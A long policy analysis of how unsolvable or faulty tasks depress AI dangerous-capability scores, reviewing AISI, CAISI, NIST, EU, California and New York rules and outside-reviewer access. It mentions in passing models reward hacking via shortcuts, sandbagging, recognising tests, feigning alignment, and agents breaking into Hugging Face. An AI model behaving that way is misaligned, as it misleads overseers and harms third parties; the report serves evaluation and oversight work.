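Suppose a category has 50 tasks, and the submitter supplies a log of a model completing one of them. If the tasks share a server image and a grader, the log shows that both work. This rules out the most damaging kind of fault, one that makes all 50 tasks unsolvable, so the requirement achieves a lot for the effort it takes. But each of the other 49 tasks may have its own files, instructions and answer key, and the log provides no evidence that those work. If 15 of those tasks were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 70%, and the category would still meet the requirement.

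Even if the submitter had picked the completed task at random, one success would be weak evidence that the other tasks can be solved. At the 95% confidence level, as many as 47 of the 50 tasks could still be unsolvable. Ruling out five or more unsolvable tasks at that level would take 22 successes on randomly chosen tasks.

In practice, the submitter needs a task that somebody has completed, so the choice is not random. Black and colleagues also recommend tests that models will not saturate for 12 to 24 months. On a test that hard, the one completed task will probably be among the easiest. The hardest tasks, which matter most for a rule-out claim, are the least likely to have proof that they can be solved.

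The compulsory log search helps with some of the other 49. Black and colleagues want submitters to look for anything that could make a model underperform, so the search should reveal a missing tool or a server that never starts, if the model gets far enough to encounter it. A wrong answer key is harder to spot, because the log looks like an ordinary failure unless the reader works out the right answer. A software flaw that nobody can exploit is hard to spot for a similar reason.

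A task can be "theoretically possible" but still unsolvable in the test, for example because the exploit takes more time than the test allows or needs a package that the model cannot install. Consulting an expert could reveal such problems. Black and colleagues list this among the recommendations but call it important, and they warn that a designer who skips it may severely underestimate what a model can do. However, the expert only has to explain how they would approach the task, not attempt it.

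The most useful recommendation may be the automated run. Ideally, prewritten responses replace the model's own, so a known solution passes through the same agent software that the model will use. Harbor's oracle agent bypasses that software. If submitters did an automated run for all 50 tasks, they would have good evidence that each environment allows a solution and that the grader accepts it. They already have to store a log for the completed task in a set folder and could store 49 more the same way, though finding the solutions would be the main work.

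AISI's reviewers examine each submission before accepting it and may ask for more than the minimum. The standard applies only to the autonomous systems suite. The faulty tasks AISI disclosed in 2026 were in cyber evaluations, so they do not show that anyone broke these rules.

### The checks that AISI promised

After those faults came to light, AISI announced in August that it was adding checks to ensure that tasks are "correctly specified and solvable by the intended route". If AISI applies these checks to every task, they would go far beyond one success per category. Checking the specification matters too, because a reference solution can pass even when the prompt misleads the model, as it did in AISI's cyber range.

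The announcement is one sentence in a list of changes that mostly concern internet access and monitoring. AISI did not say which suites the checks will cover, who will do them, or whether someone must run a solution. It does not appear to have published details since.

AISI is also auditing its past evaluations for similar misbehaviour by agents, but not for impossible tasks. It planned an independent review with METR and was still working out the scope in August. AISI says only that "a number of runs" had the misleading prompt, so such a review could establish how many of the 122 runs did. It could also recalculate the models' success rates without those runs.

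AISI has made a firmer public commitment about scores that are too high, which is to review transcripts manually for cheating. For its study of cheating, it also built an AI monitor, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on known cases to estimate how many it misses. AISI has described no comparable effort to find scores that are too low. In its July account of the impossible cyber task, AISI says that staff improved security afterwards, but not how they discovered the fault or what they did about the score.

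AISI does address low scores. Its staff helped write Dubois and colleagues' guide to reviewing transcripts, which covers unexpectedly low scores, and the submission standard requires a search for causes of underperformance. But a check at submission cannot catch a fault that appears later, such as a software package that is no longer available online.

In a safety decision, low scores deserve at least as much care as high ones, but AISI warns that faster releases could leave outside evaluators too little time to verify their results. An evaluator who can read only some of the transcripts could start with the failures that kept a model below its threshold.

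### American guidance on test quality

CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, has published advice on cheating and a draft guide to automated tests. Neither is binding on developers or outside testers.

The advice on cheating is mainly about inflated scores. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old transcripts for runs where a model succeeded by exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the test implements it. They found such successes in at least 0.3% of the logs for Cybench and 4.8% of the logs for CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. They give no matching figure for failures caused by faulty tasks.

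On CVE-Bench, some models crashed the target with a generic attack instead of exploiting the specified vulnerability. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a new rule that counts such runs as failures. The rule makes sense, but if a task's only recorded successes used the generic attack, nobody has shown that the task can be solved under the new rule. An evaluator who disallows a shortcut therefore needs to run a solution that uses the intended method.

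CAISI encourages test designers to share each task's solution, "when it exists", in a consistent, machine-readable format. An evaluator could therefore follow this advice and still use a suite in which no task has a known solution. CAISI wants the solutions mainly for transcript review, but if they included scripts, evaluators could also run those scripts to check that the tasks still work.

CAISI also wants designers to specify which tools and internet access a model should have. It found no clear preferred setting in the documentation for SWE-bench Verified, and learned only from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran the suite without internet access while CAISI ran it with access. A specification would also tell evaluators whether an existing solution applies to their setup.

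CAISI mentions that reading transcripts can reveal basic problems with tools and tasks, and that overly strict rules can hide what a model can do. Its recommended practices do not include having people attempt the tasks.

The broader guide, NIST AI 800-2, comes from the standards agency that houses CAISI. The January 2026 draft covers how to choose tests, run them and report the results, according to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide is for technical staff at developers, outside evaluators and organisations that deploy AI. CAISI took comments on the draft until the end of March.

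Some of the draft's practices would help expose unsolvable tasks. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University note that the draft has a section on debugging and suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for each task as well as totals. The draft also treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. With results for each task, a reader could list the tasks no model has solved, and the transcripts might show why.

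The Princeton researchers want the debugging section to warn more strongly and explicitly that grading errors can raise or lower measures of reliability, even more than they affect accuracy. In their study of 14 models, they measured how well agents predict their own success. If an agent solves a τ-bench task and is confident in its answer, a wrong answer key makes the agent look overconfident. When the researchers used a subset of tasks without known grading errors, the agents' predictions improved in almost every case.

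They also recommend running each task several times, and use five runs themselves. This helps to distinguish tasks that can't be solved from tasks the model failed by chance. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has a 70% chance of failing a single attempt, but a 17% chance of failing all five.

NIST's more recent work does not settle the matter either. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft announced in August, offers a four-stage method that organisations can adapt to almost any AI system. A NIST page on measurement science lists how to ensure that tests are reliable and valid among its open questions. That is a fair description of the field, but running a known solution is a simple check that testers can do before the harder questions are answered.

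### Advice from the international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government bodies that work on AI testing. Its members are the EU and nine countries, including the UK and the United States. Its July 2026 guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, advises outside evaluators who use existing tests.

The guide leaves out much of what matters for rule-out claims: how to build a test, how to interpret results, and tests of agents, which include most cyber tests. It does say that many of its practices apply to agents. The network comes closest to endorsing solvability when the guide refers readers to several other works for more detail on agents. One of these, the paper by Zhu and colleagues, requires tasks to be solvable.

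The guide's advice on quality is sensible but mild. Evaluators should inspect test items "where possible" and read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs. They should also start with small trial runs and investigate large differences from the scores that developers report. That last check can reveal a fault in the evaluator's own setup but not a wrong answer key in the test, which would lower both scores by the same amount.

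The network describes human baselines as "beneficial" because they help readers judge whether a score of, say, 10% is strong or poor. But a baseline used only for this purpose can mislead. If experts averaged 12%, a model's 10% would look respectable, but the highest possible score might be only 15%. The evaluator would need the experts' results on each task to find out.

The network advises evaluators to divide the test items into separate sets to avoid tailoring the setup to the test. Evaluators use a few items for early experiments and typically 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings. They then calculate the final score on the remaining 20–30%, which they should not look at during tuning. This is good statistical practice, but it makes defects harder to find because evaluators know least about the items that determine the score.

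Suppose a fifth of a test's 100 items are unsolvable. The evaluators tune on 75 items, and find and repair the 15 defective ones. The final 25 still include five unsolvable items, which limits the score on that set to 80%. The evaluators may discover this when they read the failed runs, but by then they know the result and might be tempted to remove items selectively.

A colleague who takes no part in the tuning could check the final items beforehand. Evaluators could also run reference solutions on all 100 items without looking at the contents of the final set. They could decide in advance how to treat any defects they find later, which fits the network's description of preregistration (fixing a study's methods before collecting data) as best practice.

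### What the EU requires of developers

Under Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act, providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them to identify and mitigate systemic risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET says regulators will presume that providers who follow a voluntary code of practice comply with the Act. Providers may also demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

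The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to define measurable levels, based on a model's capabilities, for each of four specified risks, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The model must not have reached at least one of the levels for each risk. Compliance therefore normally involves a rule-out claim, that the model falls short of some level, and low test scores are an obvious source of evidence for it.

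Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity is the most relevant to unsolvable tasks. It requires results to be "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free of methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. External validity means that the results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test, and reproducibility means that others can obtain consistent results from the same materials.

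The chapter does not mention solvable tasks, reference solutions or defect audits, but an unsolvable task is a methodological shortcoming in the ordinary sense of the words. In the earlier example, the dead server behind 20 of the 50 tasks made the model's score inaccurate. When faulty tasks could change which level the developer assigns to the model, the requirement of internal validity plausibly means the developer must find them.

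The weakness is that a developer can demonstrate internal validity with methods that would miss the fault. The glossary's many examples include large samples, statistical tests and repeated runs. A developer could run the faulty suite ten times and report 500 attempts with a narrow margin of error. The 200 attempts on the dead server would all fail, making the results look more consistent. Another team with the same files would get the same result, so the test would also appear reproducible. The list also includes "detailed inspection of trajectories", meaning transcripts, which would expose the fault, but the developer may rely on other examples.

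Two months before the final code, the American research organisation RAND published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which suggests ways to meet the same three criteria. The paper draws on fields such as psychology, economics and biology, where an experiment has internal validity if the factor under study, rather than a flaw in the experiment, explains the result. By that standard, a failure caused by a missing file does not measure the model's ability. This supports the broader reading of the code, although RAND's suggestions are preliminary and have no legal force.

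A separate provision in Appendix 3 directly addresses scores that are too low. Evaluation teams must have adequate engineering budgets and support, including to find and fix software bugs or refusals that might cause "artificially lowered capability estimates". Under the glossary, whatever follows "including" is part of the minimum, so a signatory must pay for this work. A server that is down or a broken grader is clearly a software bug, but a misleading prompt or a vulnerability that nobody can exploit is a less obvious case. The provision also guarantees only resources, so a team could spend its budget without running a single reference solution.

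The team must also have enough time to debug its tests. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. That is long enough to rerun existing solutions for a large suite, but probably not to write solutions for hundreds of difficult exploits.

The requirement could become stricter without any change to the text. Signatories must carry out evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond best practice. Several recent suites, such as TerminalWorld, already admit a task only after its reference solution passes. As this becomes more common, it will be harder to describe a suite as state of the art if its tasks haven't been checked this way. Someone would still have to decide when that has happened. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a RAND working paper, proposes a dedicated body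 for evaluation standards.

### When a low score reduces a developer's duties

Under the EU code, a low score can also reduce the further testing a developer must do. For a given risk, a signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight tests. The signatory can then skip independent external evaluation for that risk.

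Unsolvable tasks usually do little to distort comparisons between models, but only if the same tasks are broken for both. Suppose the earlier model solved 30 of 50 tasks, and ten tasks have since stopped working because a website changed. The new model solves 28 of the remaining 40, so it appears weaker than the earlier model although it is stronger. Rerunning the earlier model would reveal the error, because that model would now solve only about 24 tasks.

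Rerunning does not help if the hardest tasks were unsolvable from the start. If 20 of the 50 tasks are impossible and both models solve 28 of the other 30, they get identical scores, even though the new model might have solved ten of the hard tasks if they had worked. Only a check of the hard tasks would show that the test could not measure any such difference.

The code provides some protection. The signatory must have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the new model is materially riskier, and it must allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors. When it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, it must also apply a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties such as poor elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

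A developer could use past defect audits to set the second margin. If 8% of the tasks in its earlier suites were unsolvable, and it considers a 50% success rate dangerous, it should act at an observed score of 46%. The code does not prescribe this calculation, but it requires signatories to detail their safety margins in a report to the EU's AI Office before release. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. A developer that relies on a low score could include how many of the failed tasks it has assumed to be solvable.

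### State laws in California and New York

Some American states regulate developers directly. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess whether their models could pose a catastrophic risk, and to summarise those assessments when they release a model. Developers choose their own tests, and the law sets no standard for the tasks in them.

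Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that models that can recognise a test could undermine assessments under both the EU rules and SB 53. Its examples of provisions on the robustness and reliability of tests come from the EU code.

SB 53 could still matter for unsolvable tasks, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a large developer promised in its framework to run a reference solution for every task, California could penalise it for breaking the promise. This makes voluntary commitments enforceable, but may also discourage companies from making specific ones.

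The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer would take a legal risk if it presented a low score as proof of safety while knowing that half of its tasks were impossible. A developer that never checked whether its tasks could be solved could claim good faith, but a court might have to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on unchecked tasks.

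New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is also binding and largely follows California's approach after amendments negotiated by Governor Kathy Hochul. Like SB 53, it does not mention whether test tasks can be solved. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter about records and would have required developers to document their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. An outsider could then have repeated a task that the model had failed, but if the task was faulty, the model would have failed again. To find the fault, the outsider would also have needed to know what a correct solution looks like, or have had the time and skill to work one out.

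## Who can find defects and what outside review would need

To tell whether a task is faulty when a model fails it, a reviewer needs the task, a known solution, the grader's code, transcripts of failed runs and preferably a model strong enough to solve the task. The reviewer also needs a reason to spend time looking. Hardly anyone outside the developers has all of these.

### Motives and access

| Group | Reasons to find a defect that lowers scores | Reasons not to | What it can usually see |
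|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Higher scores to advertise, better training tasks, fewer accidents | A corrected score may require safeguards or delay a release | Everything for tasks built in-house, often less for bought tasks; the strongest models |
| Firms that build private tasks | A more reliable product | Repairs cost money, and admitting faults may cost customers | Tasks, solutions and graders; transcripts of runs they conduct |
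| Academic authors of public suites | A suite that others trust and keep using | Repairs earn little credit and make old scores hard to compare | Tasks, graders and any solutions they collected; their own transcripts |
| Government testers | Warnings that come in time | Embarrassment, and extra work before a release | Their own tasks, solutions and transcripts; some unreleased models |
| Embedded evaluators | A finding that justifies their access | They depend on the developer for future access | Whatever their agreement allows |
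| Outside researchers | A publishable result | Little funding | Public tasks and graders, published transcripts, released models |

Nobody seems to have surveyed these groups about their motives, so the two middle columns are inferences from what each group stands to gain or lose.

Firms that sell private tasks have a weak commercial reason to leave unsolvable ones in place, because their customers want tests that models won't saturate, and models can't saturate an impossible test. Nothing suggests that any firm does this on purpose, but a firm may not be suspicious enough when its hardest level of tasks stays unsolved.

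Secrecy also reduces the number of people who could notice a fault. SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, withholds solutions and scoring details from developers. It reports only summary statistics, so that developers cannot optimise for particular tasks, and it keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with nobody. A developer that suspects an answer key is wrong therefore has no way to find the error. Users filed more than 50 defect reports within months of Terminal-Bench 2.0's public release, but SecureBio's own staff have to find the defects in its private tasks.

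SecureBio regularly compares models' scores on the holdout set with their scores on its other tasks. A lower holdout score may mean the other tasks have leaked, but broken holdout tasks would also lower the score. Running reference solutions for both sets would help distinguish the two explanations.

When a test suite is public, different groups may hold different parts of the evidence. ExploitGym's academic authors know the tasks best, but OpenAI has the transcripts that would show how many of its models' successes used the intended bug. The academic authors would need those transcripts to correct their estimate of how many tasks are solvable.

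Government testers have more staff than most outside groups. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year for the UK institute, compared with roughly 21–50 people at METR and 15–20 at Apollo Research. It estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety tests of the most capable models. Writing a missing solution to a hard cyber task could take one of them weeks.

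Outside researchers can examine every file in a public suite, but they usually have weaker access to models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that limited access, limited information and short deadlines can make outside tests less rigorous. Brundage and colleagues note that connections to very large models time out, and that providers sometimes substitute a weaker version of a model without notice when demand is high. Either problem can make a model fail a sound task, so an outsider has to rule out more explanations for a failure than the developer does.

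### Do developers want to know?

A developer whose model scores just below a threshold has a reason not to examine the failed tasks. If ten of them turned out to be broken, the corrected score might cross the threshold, and the developer would have to add safeguards. Safeguards can be expensive, as OpenAI found with Astra.

But developers also have reasons to want high scores. They advertise models by their test results, and a broken task makes a good model look worse. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after progress on it had slowed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and advises outside testers on how to get the strongest performance from the company's models. It also asks capability testers to run at least a baseline through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because a stripped-down interface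 can make a model look weaker. A company that simply wanted low scores on dangerous-capability tests would have little reason to do this, although the request also shows OpenAI's product at its best.

Developers also use similar tasks in training, where impossible tasks waste computing power and can teach models bad habits. Better checks on training tasks would be worth paying for even if no safety rule required them, and the same staff and software could check the safety tests.

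Impossible tasks may also contribute to accidents. OpenAI partly blames them for the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California has since sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Checking tasks is cheap compared with such a lawsuit.

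The claim that developers lack a motive to look for defects is therefore too broad. Their motive is probably weakest when a private suite serves only to test for a dangerous capability and the model falls just short of the threshold. This describes weapons-related biology tests better than programming tests, because a company can't easily advertise a high score on the biology tests. Even an honest team may neglect such a suite, because staff with little time investigate surprising results first, and a low score on a very hard test is expected.

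### Which defects get reported

No one appears to have counted published defects by whether they raise or lower scores, so the evidence is indirect.

In safety testing, inflated scores seem to get more attention. CAISI and AISI have both published more about catching cheating than about finding faulty tasks.

OpenAI's playbook shows the same tendency. It describes five hazards that can distort a result, including "broken problems", which it says are common enough to be a standard validity risk. But its closing list of checks that evaluators should report omits broken problems. The list covers reward hacking (getting credit through a shortcut), evaluation awareness, contamination, refusals, sandbagging and "other behaviors that could undermine the result". An evaluator could follow it without mentioning a missing file, because a missing file is not a behaviour of the model. The playbook's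 example of how checking can change a score is a downward correction. METR lowered its estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon from roughly 13 hours to about six after removing successes that came from shortcuts.

Audits of programming suites such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 have focused more on unfair failures. Developers advertise their scores on these suites, and unfair failures lower those scores, so this contrast fits the idea that people look for the defects that hurt them.

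Another, more innocent explanation is that undeserved successes are easier to spot. A model that copies an answer file leaves a trace that a reviewer can search for, but the transcript of an attempt at an impossible task often looks like that of any other failure. Defects that inflate scores may also be more common in some suites, as Zhu and colleagues and *Veritas* found. A shortage of reports about unsolvable tasks is therefore poor evidence of how many there are.

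### A review in nine steps

An outside review of a suite could proceed as follows:

1. The developer freezes the tasks, environments, graders and agent software under one version number.
2. The reviewer draws a sample in which never-solved tasks make up a larger share than they do in the suite.
3. The developer gives the reviewer private access to the grader and solution for each sampled task, and says which tasks have no known solution.
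4. The reviewer runs each solution in the original environment, with the same packages and network restrictions, and checks that the grader accepts it and rejects an empty attempt.
5. The reviewer reads transcripts of the model's failed runs on the sampled tasks.
6. Experts who have not seen the solutions attempt the tasks that remain in doubt, and a few that seem sound.
7. The reviewer and the developer keep a log of every defect and repair, including their disagreements.
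8. The developer runs the model again on the repaired tasks, and the reviewer recalculates the score.
9. The reviewer publishes a summary.

The suite has to be frozen before the sample is drawn. Otherwise staff could repair the sampled tasks, and the sample would show fewer defects than the rest of the suite. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends version numbers that distinguish a change in a test's design from a bug fix. It also advises evaluators to keep full logs with an identifier for the exact code they ran. With both, a reviewer can match a score to the files that produced it.

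Staff may be unable or unwilling to produce a solution in the third step. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. A reviewer of a task suite could likewise treat every failed task without an accepted solution as one the model might have passed.

The developer should be able to respond in the log when the reviewer is mistaken. For example, a reviewer may report a package as missing when the environment downloads it at startup. Brundage and colleagues recommend documenting such responses so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

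### Hazardous solutions and leaked answers

Solutions to biology and cyber tasks can be dangerous, and a review lets more people see them. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and giving different auditors different parts of the material. Merging companies already use "clean teams", small groups who may read confidential files but take no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict.

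A reviewer could also check that a solution works without reading it. The developer would run the hidden solution while the reviewer controlled the environment and watched the grader's output. This protects the content well, but the reviewer would have to trust the developer's claim that the solution took the intended route. A specialist with the right clearance could read a few of the hidden solutions to check that claim.

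Early technical aids exist for this kind of work. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried using software called PySyft with secure hardware to protect each side's material from the other. According to Brundage and colleagues, they have used it only on small systems that are not in production.

Leaks are a separate danger, because models might be trained on the answers. SecureBio's tests include canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that help reveal whether a task has leaked. SecureBio also prohibits developers from training on any part of its tests. In a review of its tasks, SecureBio could give the solutions to the reviewer without showing them to the developer.

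The published summary need not reveal anything useful to an attacker or a model. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for as much transparency as possible, including enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. As AISI summarises the piece, evaluators should still withhold sensitive material such as datasets on weapons or cyberattacks. Publishing how many sampled tasks have an accepted solution, are defective or remain unresolved meets both aims.

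### What a sample of 60 tasks shows

Suppose a reviewer checks 60 randomly chosen tasks from a suite of 300 and finds six defective. The best estimate for the whole suite is 10%, or 30 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 58 tasks, or about 4% to 19%. The same result from a very large suite would give a wider interval, about 4% to 21%, because the 60 tasks would be a much smaller share of the suite.

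That range can be too wide for a safety decision. Suppose the model passed 126 tasks (42%), the threshold is 50%, and all the defects make tasks unsolvable. The model then solved 44% of the sound tasks if 13 tasks are defective, but 52% if 58 are. The sample is enough to show that the suite needs repair, but not whether the model is above the threshold.

The reviewer can do better by checking only the tasks that nobody has solved by the intended route under the test's conditions, since every unsolvable task must be among them. If the suite has 50 such tasks, the reviewer could check all 50 with less effort than the random sample took.

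If 30 of the 50 tasks prove to have working solutions, 20 remain in doubt. Counting all 20 as passes raises the model's total from 126 to 146, still below the threshold of 150. The rule-out claim therefore holds against this objection, even though nobody knows whether those 20 tasks can be solved. The reviewer could have stopped once no more than 23 tasks remained in doubt. According to AISI's summary, France's AI evaluation institute similarly advises that, when resources are limited, the first step is to work out what matters for the decision.

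The sample should still include a few tasks that models have solved. The graders for these tasks may reject some correct answers or accept wrong ones, and models may have solved some of the tasks through a shortcut.

In a suite as large as ExploitGym, the reviewer would have to sample from the never-solved tasks too, and then weight the results. Suppose the reviewer checks 60 of the 198 never-solved tasks and finds 24 defective, then checks 20 of the other 700 and finds one. Together that is 25 defective out of 80, or 31%, which greatly overstates the rate for the suite. Weighting each group's defect rate by the group's size gives about 114 defective out of 898, or 13%.

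### Cost and release deadlines

The checks are fairly cheap. If two experts each spent eight hours per task on 20 doubtful tasks, they would work 320 hours, which would cost roughly $19,000 at METR's rate of about $60 an hour. People who can write exploits may charge much more, but even at $300 an hour the total would be $96,000.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic outside audit of a frontier AI system costs $300,000 to $600,000. Several of them work for groups that might carry out such audits, so they know the costs but also have an interest in the market. By their figures, blind expert attempts would be affordable as part of an audit. Writing new solutions could cost far more, which is another reason to stop once the remaining tasks cannot change the decision.

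Release deadlines are a more serious obstacle. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a new model, and often get only days. But most of a task review doesn't need the new model. Reviewers can run solutions, inspect graders and commission expert attempts months earlier, which leaves only the failed transcripts and the new scores for the period before release.

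An early review also stays useful as long as the suite doesn't change. New models can only shorten the list of never-solved tasks, so a review of the whole list still covers the tasks that remain. Someone would still have to rerun the solutions shortly before each test.

### What Anthropic's evaluators can see

On October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received access much like its own employees'. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR staff do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

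Test tasks are not in any of those excluded categories, so METR's staff can probably open the tasks, graders and transcripts behind a low score. This would be a big change from reviewing documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February risk report, lists among its evidence five passages redacted from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR would not learn of a dead server from that evidence unless it happened to ask and someone at Anthropic knew.

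METR's publication rights are also strong enough for a task review. Anthropic can't veto its findings but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. If Anthropic removed the description of a broken task, METR could presumably still report that the task was broken.

The announced terms give METR the means to check tasks but do not call for such checks. Anthropic expects evaluators to have the expertise to notice when an evaluation fails, but the example Infobae reports is a model that pretends to be aligned, not a task that nobody can solve.

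Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers, with METR alone in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evidence about hard tasks would be most valuable in that area, because Anthropic still relies on Mythos falling short of its higher biology threshold. SecureBio's principles call for independent public reports where disclosure is appropriate, but they apply to its tests of models and may not cover a review of a developer's document.

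SecureBio also supplied one of the biology tests in Anthropic's September system card. If the risk report relied on that test, SecureBio would be reviewing conclusions based partly on its own tasks. Someone else should check those tasks, however careful SecureBio is.

### What OpenAI's assessors can see

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on their work, the assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, monitoring systems, and training and evaluation data. This could include everything a task review needs, but each group has a fixed subject.

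Transluce's assignment is the closest to a review of tests. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will examine the "quality and coverage" of OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations, which test how a model behaves. He says this first engagement will last six weeks. The two organisations intend to follow it with about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how evaluation results inform release decisions. Unsolvable tasks could well come up in a review of quality. But the tests that kept Astra below Critical in biology measure capability, so they appear to fall outside the scope of all four assignments.

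METR and Apollo Research might find impossible tasks in OpenAI's training data. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can read samples of what the model did in training and in tests. Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. A task that a model can complete only by breaking a rule is directly relevant to both studies. The fourth group, Goodfire, will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

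The rules on talking to staff could slow a search for defects. Under Apollo's agreement, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on a pre-approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An engineer who knows that a test server keeps crashing is more likely to have mentioned it on Slack than in a formal report.

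OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns in a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo should be able to prove fairly easily on its own that a task is broken if it can run the task. The rule is more restrictive for other kinds of problem, such as pressure to hurry a test.

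OpenAI also connects the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The controls a model needs depend on its scores on capability tests, which are not controls. Assessors could therefore find that every control works properly but miss a faulty test that had made a stricter control seem unnecessary.

### Standards for evaluators and auditors

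The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, Transluce and SecureBio, has a standard for outside evaluations called AEF-1. According to SecureBio, the standard covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, freedom to choose methods, transparent reporting and the protection of sensitive information. Most of these rules concern the relationship between evaluator and developer. SecureBio adds practices of its own, such as holdout sets and published corrections, but does not list a check that every task can be solved.

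Some of SecureBio's rules would still help. SecureBio says in its public reports when it had too little access to judge a model's abilities properly, and it gives enough detail for readers to interpret the results. It could extend these rules by stating how many of the tasks a model failed have a solution that SecureBio has run.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, goes further on test quality. The paper, whose lead author is at the auditing research group AVERI, calls for auditors to ensure that evaluations measure what they are claimed to measure. It also calls for adequate elicitation, a representative range of inputs, and a check that the tested system matches the one in use. Its discussion of valid evaluations covers sandbagging and overfitting but does not mention unsolvable tasks. An auditor could reasonably treat solvability as part of validity, but might overlook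 it if rushed.

At the lowest of the paper's four levels of assurance, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing had produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That statement would be true of any model if the auditor's tasks were impossible. At the next level, the auditor might confirm that it had reproduced the company's own capability tests, but if a test relied on a server that was down, the auditor would get the same low score as the company.

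Auditors are more likely to find such a fault if they can choose their own methods, and Brundage and colleagues support letting them do so. OpenAI has described some of its outside testing as open-ended, with teams applying their own methods. Testing a model on different tasks can show that a score is suspiciously low, but finding the cause requires access to the original suite. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists confirming a developer's claims and adding independent methods as separate purposes of outside assessment. A task review needs to do both, since the reviewer has to examine the developer's files with methods the developer did not choose.

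### Reviewers who depend on the developer

Developers choose their outside reviewers and sometimes pay them. SecureBio accepts payment from companies for some assessments to cover its costs. It discloses these payments and never lets them depend on the results. Brundage and colleagues consider such a rule necessary but insufficient, because a reviewer may still fear losing future work or access after an unwelcome finding. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once that client provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. Because there are so few frontier developers, a single one could easily provide a larger share of a specialised AI auditor's fees.

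The collapse of the energy company Enron shows the danger of reviewing one's own work. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $27 million from Enron for consulting and $25 million for auditing, and it audited some work it had helped design. A firm that builds tasks for a developer and then certifies them would be in a similar position.

Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay the reviewers instead. Brundage and colleagues see promise in these arrangements but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

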